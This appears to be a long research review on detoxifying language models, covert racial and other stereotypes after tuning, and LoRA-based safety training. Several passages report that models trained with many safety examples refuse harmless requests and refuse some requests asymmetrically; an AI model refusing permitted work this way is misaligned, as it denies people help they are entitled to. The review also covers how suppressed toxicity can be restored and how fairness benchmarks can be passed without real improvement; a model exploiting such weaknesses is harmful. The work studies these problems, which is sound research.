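Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The earlier explanation therefore leaves most of the effect unexplained, even in GPT-2, the model it was based on and fits best.

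DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the feed-forward layers. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, based on whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the original activation was positive or negative. Activations fell in the neurons that pointed towards toxicity and rose in those that pointed away from it, which they describe as promoting "anti-toxicity". The table gives each group's share of these neurons.

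| Value vector | Original activation | Change | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

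These are shares of neurons, not of the fall in toxicity. The earlier account was about the first group. Patching that group alone reproduced about 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama, where it made up a quarter of the neurons. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

The four groups are less of a discovery than they sound, because they cover every combination of two signs, so any neuron that contributes less to toxicity must fall into one of them. In Llama, each group's share of neurons is about what random changes in activation would produce. GPT-2's shares are uneven mainly because 87% of its neurons had negative activations before DPO. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how toxic its value vector was. Between 42% and 48% of neurons contributed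 more to toxicity after DPO. Patching left these neurons out, which probably explains how it could outperform DPO.

DPO's effect is the small net result of a great many changes that mostly cancel out, and this finding holds up. The later paper thus corrects the claim about where the reduction in toxicity comes from, and strengthens the claim that DPO suppresses toxicity without removing it. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are only "thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. The second conclusion is a conjecture, since they did not test how easily the toxicity returned.

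Their work also makes it harder to define a "toxic component". Researchers can point to particular vectors in GPT-2, but deleting a few hundred neurons in the larger models would probably have little effect. A single probe direction may also be too simple a picture of toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions for different kinds of toxic language in GPT-2, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another.

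### CausalDetox and the word "unlearns"

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for toxicity in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. A model with about 8 billion parameters typically has around a thousand of them.

They ranked the heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Let $Z$ be a feature that is either present ($z$) or absent, and let $y$ be the outcome "toxic". Then

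$$\text{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y,\ \ Y(Z=z)=y\big)$$

A feature's score is the chance that the text would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it. For example, if 30 of 100 prompts lead to toxic text whether or not a head is active, 50 never do, and 20 do only when the head is active, the head's score is 0.20.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text under the same conditions, so Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound from labelled examples. They predicted toxicity from each head's output while adjusting for a summary of what all the heads shared, such as the topic. How far the result can be read as causal depends on how good that adjustment is, and they do not claim to have fully identified causes.

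They used the chosen heads in two ways. Steering adds a vector to the heads' outputs each time the model runs, while fine-tuning permanently changes the heads' weights. According to the abstract, the method achieves "up to 5.34%" greater toxicity reduction than the baselines, and the fine-tuning "permanently unlearns toxic representations". The 5.34% figure comes from a steering test, which left the weights unchanged, so it isn't evidence of unlearning. The test used ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites. Qwen-7B scored 0.4345 with an older steering method and 0.3811 with theirs, a difference of 5.34 points on a scale of 100, or about 12% of the older method's score.

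They tested fine-tuning without steering on one model and one dataset, Llama-3-8B on prompts derived from ToxiGen:

| Treatment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2499 |
| 18 heads fine-tuned | 0.2200 |
| 36 heads fine-tuned | 0.2305 |
| 36 heads switched off | 0.2088 |
| 36 heads steered | 0.1829 |
| 36 heads fine-tuned and steered | 0.1689 |

Fine-tuning 18 heads lowered the toxicity score by 0.030, less than the reported spread of 0.034 in the original model's score. Steering lowered it much more. Even switching off the 36 top-ranked heads left about 84% of the original score, so most of the toxicity did not depend on them. The ranking was still somewhat useful, because switching off 36 heads chosen by an ordinary probe lowered the score by only 4% and badly damaged the text.

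A more basic objection to the word "unlearns" is that the objective trains the chosen heads to be both necessary and sufficient for predicting toxicity, which means encoding it more clearly. The paper itself describes the fine-tuning as concentrating toxic representations in those heads. In a plot of one head's outputs, toxic and harmless texts lie further apart after fine-tuning than before.

Wang and colleagues cite results on other datasets as evidence that the model had unlearned general toxic concepts. But they steered the fine-tuned model in those tests too, and on one dataset it scored 0.205, against 0.216 for an untuned model with similar steering. They did not try to recover the toxicity or compare the fine-tuned model with one that had never seen toxic text. The method is useful because it made a model somewhat less toxic and its toxicity easier to steer, but this is closer to organising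 toxic knowledge than to unlearning it.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REPO. A small classifier is trained to tell toxic from harmless continuations by the model's hidden states, and the model is trained to make this harder. A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, and the difference was especially large in the activations of the neurons most closely aligned with toxicity.

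REPO's deeper changes hardly show on the usual test, RealToxicityPrompts, where Gemma-2B's average toxicity score fell from 0.486 to 0.215 with REPO and to 0.244 with DPO. The methods differed more when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried to restore the toxicity. REPO's models stayed less toxic than the alternatives in nearly every comparison, although some of the attempts on GPT-2 still raised their toxicity noticeably. Training can therefore change a model more deeply than DPO does, but even REPO, which was designed to erase toxicity, did not erase it completely.

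### From remaining components to an unsafe model

It is tempting to conclude from these studies that detoxified models are unsafe. The argument needs four premises:

1. Components that promoted toxic text in the original model are still present after detoxification.
2. Those components cause toxic text when they are active.
3. Something likely to happen in use will activate them strongly enough.
4. The resulting text will reach people and do harm often enough to matter.

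The DPO experiments support the first premise well, at least for DPO and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for the second is good in GPT-2, where subtracting one vector lowered toxicity, but weaker in the larger models, where the cause seems to be the combined effect of many neurons.

Whether the toxic components activate depends on who uses the model and how. Someone who downloads the weights can alter them, but anyone who wants toxic text can use the original base model instead if it is also public. Accidental cases are more worrying. Toxicity may return after harmless fine-tuning, or a user may write a prompt unlike any in the tests. Even without tampering or an accident, GPT-2 still had an average toxicity score of 0.208 on the hardest prompts after DPO.

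The last premise depends mostly on how the model is deployed. A chatbot for children and a tool that sorts invoices could use the same weights, and an output filter might catch most of the toxic text the model still produces.

A toxic component seems harmless if ordinary use never activates it, but "never" is difficult to establish. If a developer tests 3,000 ordinary prompts and sees no toxic output, the true rate of toxic output could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and a popular service would receive that many prompts in minutes. Evidence that the component remains in the weights is useful here because it shows that rare failures are possible and worth searching for.

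Another objection is that a model needs toxic knowledge to recognise toxicity, which it must do to moderate content well. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, from none up to 25% of the data. The more 4chan text the training data contained, the better the model detected toxicity and the more toxic its output became. But when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity, those trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained with none. They think a model that represents toxicity more clearly is easier to steer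 away from it.

Finding a toxic direction in a detoxified model does not prove that removal failed. The model trained without 4chan had a toxic direction too. About 6 of the 50 words closest to it were toxic, compared with 11 for the model trained with the most 4chan, so "clean" web text evidently contains enough abuse for a model to learn the concept. By the standard of Yoon and colleagues, a detoxified model should resemble one retrained without the toxic documents, and that retrained model might well have a toxic direction of its own.

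A model needs a representation of insults to recognise them, but it may not need the neurons that make it more likely to write them. The objection therefore does not justify keeping every toxic component. It is still unclear whether training can separate the representation from those neurons. REPO left Gemma-2B's score on a test of general knowledge unchanged, but that test does not measure how well a model recognises abuse.

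### Whether LoRA is to blame

LoRA freezes the original weights, so every toxic value vector remains in a LoRA-tuned model, though an adapter could in principle cancel such a vector. Full fine-tuning could have changed those vectors in GPT-2 but left them almost untouched. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) observed that full fine-tuning changes weights in relatively many directions, but this flexibility evidently doesn't guarantee that training will remove toxicity.

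The objective and the length of training may matter more than the number of trainable weights. A slight shift in the hidden states is enough to satisfy DPO, but longer training might change more. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes an experiment on a small model that outputs which attributes an input has. Training the model's other outputs could weaken its internal representation of a suppressed attribute, even when the training did not target that attribute. Toxicity in a language model could fade in the same way, with or without LoRA, but the experiment is too simple to show that it does.

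The DPO results suggest that low rank should not be much of an obstacle to suppressing toxicity. In the four models that Yang and colleagues studied, subtracting a single direction from the final hidden state achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A rank-1 update can push hidden states along one direction, so an adapter with enough training might do much of what full fine-tuning did. This is an inference, because subtracting a vector by hand is not the same as learning to do so. An update can also be too weak to outweigh the original response, as in the spectral account.

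None of this shows that the two methods leave the same toxic components behind. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* argues that they change a model in structurally different ways, not just to different degrees. To attribute the remaining toxic components to LoRA, a researcher would have to detoxify the same model with each method until the two resulting models' outputs were equally toxic, then compare the value vectors, the activations and how easily the toxicity returned. The two DPO studies did not include LoRA, and Wang and colleagues leave combining LoRA with their head selection to future work.

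## Stereotypes and covert bias after open toxicity falls

Detoxification targets abusive wording, so a model can stop producing insults and still treat social groups differently. In 2021, two groups of researchers found that detoxification could even widen this difference. Later studies have looked mainly at covert bias, which appears in a model's associations or decisions even though it rejects the stereotype when asked directly. Most of them tested models that a developer had already finished tuning, so the bias in these studies cannot be attributed to adapters.

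### Worse text for minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways, none of which used adapters. One was ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, two steered the model away from toxic words during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Some tweets contained words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Others came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in what they call White-aligned English.

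Detoxification made the models worse at predicting all of these tweets, but not equally. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues turned up the strength of the other steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. That is an extreme case, and their main comparison used a far weaker setting than the method's default.

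Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's, since high perplexity on a dialect doesn't show what a user would notice. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse when the prompt was in African American English, especially at staying on topic. For one method, workers preferred the detoxified model's continuation for staying on topic only half as often with African American English prompts as with White-aligned ones. The test used just 50 prompts in each dialect, but its results agree with the perplexity figures.

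Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reported a similar drawback without fine-tuning the language model. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on web text, after removing the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic. They also filtered the models' output with a separate classifier. The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the documents. Combined with the output filter, it cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 44% to 1% for harmless prompts, and from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts.

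By the usual measures, the treatments almost completely succeeded. But they also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups and text by their members. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification, which is expected once real toxicity becomes rare.

Xu and colleagues attribute the uneven damage to the labelled data that all four of their methods use. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Minority groups are also frequent targets of abuse, so words such as "gay" appear unusually often in comments that really are toxic. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. If, for example, it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless posts in African American English and 2% of other harmless posts, a developer who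 used it to filter training data would remove a fifth of the harmless examples of the dialect and almost none of the others.

An adapter trained on the same labels would probably learn the same error. Neither study tested this, but in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, preference training amplified annotators' bias with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A toxicity test would not reveal the problem, because a model that avoids a subject altogether will score well. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

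### Direct and indirect questions about race

The 2021 studies measured how well models handled text by and about minorities. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested stereotypes instead. It compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that its developer, Meta, had tuned to follow instructions and avoid harm. The two share the same pretraining, so any difference comes from Meta's tuning. The researchers did not add an adapter.

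The 9,232 prompts cover three stereotypes, which link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative qualities in general. For example, a direct prompt asks how far the model agrees that one of the words "walkman" and "grenade" is more related to black and the other to white. An indirect prompt lists the two words and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The two kinds of prompt otherwise match closely in length, wording and content.

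An unbiased model should never agree with the stereotype when asked directly. The indirect prompts require it to pair the words, so it should produce the stereotyped pairing half the time.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Indirect, told to treat the words purely as colours | – | 93.6% | 50% |
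| Indirect, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% | 50% |

Meta's tuning removed most of the agreement with stereotypes, but the stereotyped pairings became much more common. Someone who ran only the direct test would have concluded that the tuning had nearly solved the problem.

The last two rows make the result harder to interpret. The tuned model gave almost the same answers when the prompt said that black and white were colours, and it chose the stereotyped pairing less than half the time when given names that indicate race. It may therefore have been following the common use of "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones, without reference to people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever the cause. That standard is defensible for a product people will use, but the 91.4% does not show that the model links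 Black people with grenades.

As an explanation, they suggest that the tuned model avoids stereotypes when it represents a prompt as being about race, but that tuning made it less likely to represent ambiguous prompts that way. They compare this to "race blindness" in people, who may overlook discrimination because they avoid thinking about race.

To test the idea, they used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They ran the indirect prompts and saved the model's internal activations for "black" and "white". They then asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. If $\Delta P$ is the resulting change in an answer's probability, averaged over the layers from which the activations came, their race-blindness score is

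$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means the saved activations pushed the answer towards "color". The tuned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the prompt specified colours. With racial names it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model's scores stayed close to zero throughout, with a slight lean towards race.

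These results fit the explanation, but they come from the 8B model, not the 70B. The tuned 8B model gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the tuned 70B model, so it doesn't show the contrast that the explanation is meant to account for, between good answers to direct questions and bad answers to indirect ones.

### A LoRA adapter that reduced bias

Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence by strengthening the tuned 8B model's representation of race. They first did this without training, by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white." This reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32.

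They then trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on 431 examples in which the prompt used the two words ambiguously and the answer treated them as referring to race. One answer was that White and Black employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of disparities in enforcement.

An adapter on the first 20 layers cut stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.3%. It also cut stereotyped answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers to BBQ questions about Black and White people from 46.5% to 26.4%. An adapter on the last 12 layers reduced the three rates less, to 58.7%, 15.1% and 40.7%. Adapting every layer reduced stereotyped direct answers to 0.5%, but the model failed to give an explicit answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before training and 3.7% with the early-layer adapter. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from not answering.

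This experiment is a counterexample to the idea that a low-rank adapter is too limited to change a bias. Das and colleagues found that adapters of rank 2 to 8 barely altered toxic behaviour, but they probably trained them for only about 20 updates. The settings that Sun and colleagues list imply roughly 190 updates at four times the learning rate. Sun and colleagues did not fully fine-tune a model for comparison, so their experiment cannot show which method would have reduced the bias more. It also targeted the meaning of two words, a much narrower task than removing stereotypes in general.

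This result raises doubts about detoxification methods that discourage any mention of a sensitive subject, because in this case the model became less biased after training that made it mention race more. Sun and colleagues warn that such training could have side effects on tasks they did not test.

### Separate training against toxicity and bias

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained separate adapters to reduce toxicity and bias and found that the two responded to different methods, which suggests that they are not one problem. All the training was in English, and the main tests were in other languages.

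They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using QLoRA at rank 64 throughout. Supervised fine-tuning against toxicity used about 95,000 non-toxic comments from news sites, and DPO used the pairs of toxic and harmless continuations that Lee and colleagues had built for GPT-2. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on only the harmless halves of those pairs, to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

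The table shows the expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations, scored by Perspective and averaged over 16 languages other than English.

| Model | Before | Supervised, news comments | Supervised, harmless halves | DPO, full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
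| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

(The paper also gives 0.481 as Gemma's original score, which would not change the pattern.)

Supervised fine-tuning on harmless text made every model more toxic, while DPO reduced toxicity in all of them. The results in English were similar. The adapters themselves cannot explain the increase, because DPO used adapters of the same kind and rank. Too little training cannot explain it either, since one pass through the news comments in batches of four takes almost 24,000 updates.

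The training objective is a likely cause, because supervised fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of a particular toxic answer. But this would better explain why toxicity failed to fall than why it rose. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and they often treated a toxic opening as a quotation or a headline. After supervised fine-tuning on news comments, they more often repeated the toxic parts of the prompt or continued it in a harmful way. Training on the harmless halves produced the most explicit slurs. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have weakened a behavior that had kept toxicity down. It also used a learning rate 30 times as high as DPO's, so the two objectives might differ less at matched settings.

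For bias, supervised fine-tuning was more effective than DPO. Neplenbroek and colleagues used Panda, a dataset of sentences in which annotators had changed people's gender, race or age, such as changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". Training on it reduced bias in nearly all cases on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and a multilingual version of BBQ. DPO on a dataset of biased and unbiased answers reduced bias on all three tests only for the two Aya models. The researchers think DPO might have reduced bias much as it reduced toxicity if that dataset had contained more than its 1,100 prompts.

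Bias fell unevenly across groups. On the English BBQ questions, training Llama 3.1 on Panda reduced age and gender bias but had little effect on other types. On StereoSet, gender bias fell in all six languages tested, while racial bias fell clearly in English, Korean and Turkish but not in French or German. Religious bias, which Panda does not cover, fell only in English and Spanish.

Both kinds of improvement carried over from English, although less well to languages with less training data. But the fine-tuned models often switched to English when given a prompt in another language, and training on Panda sharply reduced their ability to answer general-knowledge questions. After DPO against toxicity, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often, but the Aya models did not, so a switch to English cannot explain the Aya models' lower toxicity scores.

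Neplenbroek and colleagues report results for each model only on the problem it was trained to reduce, either toxicity or bias, so they cannot show what happened to stereotypes when toxicity fell. They do show that a developer who picks a training method because it lowers toxicity has no reason to assume it will also work well for reducing bias.

### Nine kinds of bias in finished models

Developers of current models usually train against toxicity and bias at the same time. Kumar and colleagues tested seven finished models with about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. They added no adapters and had no untreated versions for comparison, so the results show only where bias is high or low after tuning.

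Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, leaving out refusals and irrelevant answers. They treat 0.5 as neutral. Averaged over all models and tasks, the scores were:

| Kind of bias | Stereotype score | Refusals | Published benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.838 | 9.6% | 2 |
| Social class | 0.758 | 12.3% | 2 |
| Caste | 0.727 | 17.4% | 1 |
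| Health | 0.724 | 6.9% | 2 |
| Accent or language | 0.711 | 12.6% | 1 |
| Gender | 0.654 | 13.5% | 8 |
| Country | 0.650 | 12.9% | 1 |
| Race | 0.606 | 18.1% | 7 |
| Religion | 0.581 | 17.7% | 4 |

Race and religion, which researchers have tested often, had the lowest scores. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers work hardest on the biases for which benchmarks exist, though they acknowledge that the training data could also explain the pattern. The correlation between scores and the number of benchmarks is looser than they describe. They write that no model inverts the ranking, but GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on gender, which has eight benchmarks, than on caste, accent or country, which have one each.

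The models also refused prompts with negative stereotypes more often than those with positive ones. In fill-in-the-blank sentences about caste, they refused 8.7% of prompts with an insulting description and 1.0% of those with a flattering one. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models answered, they nearly always picked the stereotyped group in both cases. A toxicity filter would probably miss the flattering sentences, because calling one caste pure does not openly insult anyone.

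Kumar and colleagues' main claim is that models reproduce stereotypes unless a task looks like a bias test. The results from their seven tasks only partly support this. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| Task | Type | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person for a role or benefit | Direct | 0.99 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Picking the more plausible sentence | Direct | 0.54 | 0.16–0.82 |
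| Writing a longer comparison | Partly direct | 0.61 | 0.32–0.98 |
| Completing a sentence | Indirect | 0.90 | 0.57–0.99 |
| Filling in a blank | Indirect | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Choosing how a story continues | Indirect | 0.25 | 0.15–0.38 |
| Assigning people to roles | Indirect | 0.63 | 0.07–0.98 |

The most direct task had one of the two highest average scores, and an indirect task had the lowest. Four of the seven models averaged higher scores on the direct tasks than on the indirect ones.

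How often models choose stereotypes may depend more on the available answers than on whether the task is direct. In the story task, models could choose a neutral continuation, and they usually avoided the stereotyped one. In the fill-in-the-blank task, they had to pick the most logical choice from a list of groups, so a model that answered at all had to name one. The role task has another problem, because its instructions were to assign people "based on common societal perceptions". A model could follow them accurately by repeating a stereotype it would not otherwise apply.

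Nevertheless, one test is not enough to judge how prone a model is to stereotypes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when judging which sentence was more plausible and 0.87 when completing sentences. An auditor who ran only one of these tasks would have called the model either strongly resistant to stereotypes or strongly prone to them.

### Decisions under pressure

A model can also make the same choice for two groups but abandon it more easily for one of them. The *FairStress* benchmark, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, measures this difference. In each of its 300 scenarios, a model must choose between two people, such as applicants for an engineering job or patients who both need the last dose of a medicine.

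Each FairStress test swaps the candidates' identities and then adds an argument for changing the decision, such as a senior leader's private recommendation of Candidate B. Every argument has a matching version in favour of the other candidate. In a hypothetical example, a model always picks the better-qualified applicant at first. After the argument, it switches to the other candidate 10% of the time if the better-qualified applicant is White and 25% of the time if they are Black. FairStress would measure this 15-point gap, which a test without the argument would miss.

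Ai2 ran the benchmark on open models such as Llama and Qwen and on models from the Claude and GPT families, and covered several stages of training. The models' choices were nearly symmetrical without demographic information, but became less symmetrical as the scenarios made identity more explicit. The same argument could have different effects depending on which group it favoured. The models' explanations and internal activations also differed.

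These findings complicate the race-blindness explanation. If covert bias arose only because a model had not detected race, stating the candidates' race should have made its decisions more even, but the asymmetry grew. The two results may still be compatible, because an asymmetry can favour either group. When Sun and colleagues used racial names, the tuned Llama 3 70B also departed from an even split, but in the direction opposite to the stereotype. That would also be unfair under FairStress's standard of equal treatment, though Ai2 acknowledges that other definitions of fairness might allow a model to take past discrimination into account.

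FairStress does not compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so it cannot show that either is responsible for the asymmetry.

### How long models reason about stereotypes

Another indirect test for bias is to count the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Lee and Lai (2025), of Washington University in St. Louis and Rutgers University, did this in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, the preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. They tested five finished models and did no fine-tuning.

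The method imitates the psychological test behind WEAT, in which people sort words while a computer times them. A researcher might tell the model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", then ask where "Steve" belongs. In a separate prompt, the researcher reverses the rule. Both questions are easy, so a consistent difference in the length of the model's reasoning suggests that one pairing is harder for it.

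OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was statistically significant in nine of ten tests, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead reasoned for longer when the rule matched the stereotype. It often identified the test, and the abbreviation for the original psychological test appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning.

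The models' refusals differed in the same way. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when it matched. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse the less stereotyped request more often, which a toxicity test would not detect. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because these responses tend to be long and would have distorted the token counts.

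Longer reasoning is weak evidence of prejudice, because all five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. An unusual instruction may take more steps to check, whether or not it concerns people. The extra tokens show that the models had learned the usual associations, but a model may need to know a stereotype to recognise and avoid it.

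More reasoning can reduce covert bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that enabling reasoning lowered bias on indirect tests by up to 91%, though the effect varied with the model and the type of bias. The models were not retrained, so this bias depends on how a model is run as well as on its weights.

### Whether indirect tests predict harm

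Few people will ask a model to write "black" or "white" next to "grenade". Critics can reasonably object that an odd answer in a word-association task may not affect a hiring decision or a medical recommendation, where the model has relevant facts and the subject is clearly a person.

Some evidence supports this objection. Abdullah X found only a weak and very uncertain correlation between models' associations with Chilean surnames and their scoring of applications. With racial names, which are closer to what a real application contains, Llama 3 70B showed the reverse of the stereotyped pattern. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also reports that earlier researchers found, in controlled hiring tests, that a simple instruction to avoid bias could greatly reduce or eliminate it. The paper investigates whether such instructions still work when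 the prompt includes realistic details about the job and the employer, which is a fair doubt to raise about the earlier results.

However, Lee and Lai cite Bai and colleagues, who found a correlation between models' word associations and their tendency to make biased decisions. FairStress also found asymmetries in models' decisions, so its results do not depend on a link between associations and behaviour. But it found many of these asymmetries by adding persuasive arguments, and it is unknown how often real users would supply such arguments.

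Direct tests are not a safe alternative. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ from 79.9% to about 93% by training it on a single example. Putting the same example in the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy to about 99%, higher than the 96.1% of the developer's own instruction-tuned version. They found that passing the benchmark this way did not make the model fairer. A developer who fine-tunes an adapter and sees a large improvement on BBQ may therefore have taught the model little more than how to answer that kind of question.

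Tests that resemble the intended use give the best evidence about harm. *HALF* (2025) evaluated eight models on 12 datasets chosen to reflect realistic uses and gave more weight to biases that could do serious harm. It found that strong performance on neutral benchmarks did not guarantee fairness in these settings. A developer who has detoxified a hiring tool would therefore still need to test it on matched job applications, regardless of its toxicity and association scores.

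The damage that Xu and colleagues found is easier to connect to what users experience. If a detoxified model drifts off topic when someone writes in African American English, that person gets a worse answer, even if the model never expresses a stereotype.

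## How much cheap safety tuning achieves and how long it lasts

A small adapter trained with few safety examples can make a model much less willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three early open models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) to follow instructions, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe replies, mostly refusals. They trained every model with LoRA at rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in the LLaMA models.

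Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, made the answers much less harmful, as measured by both OpenAI's moderation service and a scoring model that Bianchi and colleagues had trained. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA 7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

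The settings used by Bianchi and colleagues allow about 600 updates, compared with perhaps 20 in the experiment by Das and colleagues. This makes it even harder to attribute the toxicity that remained in the Das experiment to low rank alone. But refusing a request is a narrower skill than continuing any passage without abuse, and Bianchi and colleagues did not fully fine-tune a model for comparison.

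Too many safety examples can make a model overcautious. The researchers tested the models on 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. After training with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded to more than half of them as if they were unsafe. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

Models whose safety training examples were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") more often than models whose examples were phrased as instructions. Even the model without safety training usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it would argue for the same claim when told to. Bianchi and colleagues did not label the prompts by target group, so they could not tell whether the models remained more harmful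 towards some groups than others.

### Adapters as the only safety training

Later work has tried LoRA on reasoning models. Training a model to reason often makes it less safe, and safety training afterwards often makes its reasoning worse. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested whether LoRA could avoid this trade-off. It trained three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either rank-1 LoRA for ten passes or full fine-tuning for five. It plotted safety against reasoning accuracy after every pass, so the comparison did not depend on where training stopped.

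The LoRA models became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones but kept nearly all of their reasoning ability, which full fine-tuning reduced. In the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off of any rank. Adapting 16 middle layers worked almost as well as adapting all 48, and better than adapting 16 early or late ones.

The researchers think that full fine-tuning harmed reasoning because it changed the weights in many directions that refusing did not require. They also prove a result about when a low rank is sufficient, although only for linear regression. If the new task is a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its intrinsic dimension is

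$$d = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

and an adapter of rank $r$ below $d$ must leave an error of at least

$$L \ge C\Big(1-\frac{r}{d}\Big)$$

where $C$ is the error from always predicting zero. A task with ten equal singular values has a dimension of 10, so a rank-2 adapter would leave at least 80% of that error however long it trained. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, $d$ is close to 1 and even rank 1 may be enough.

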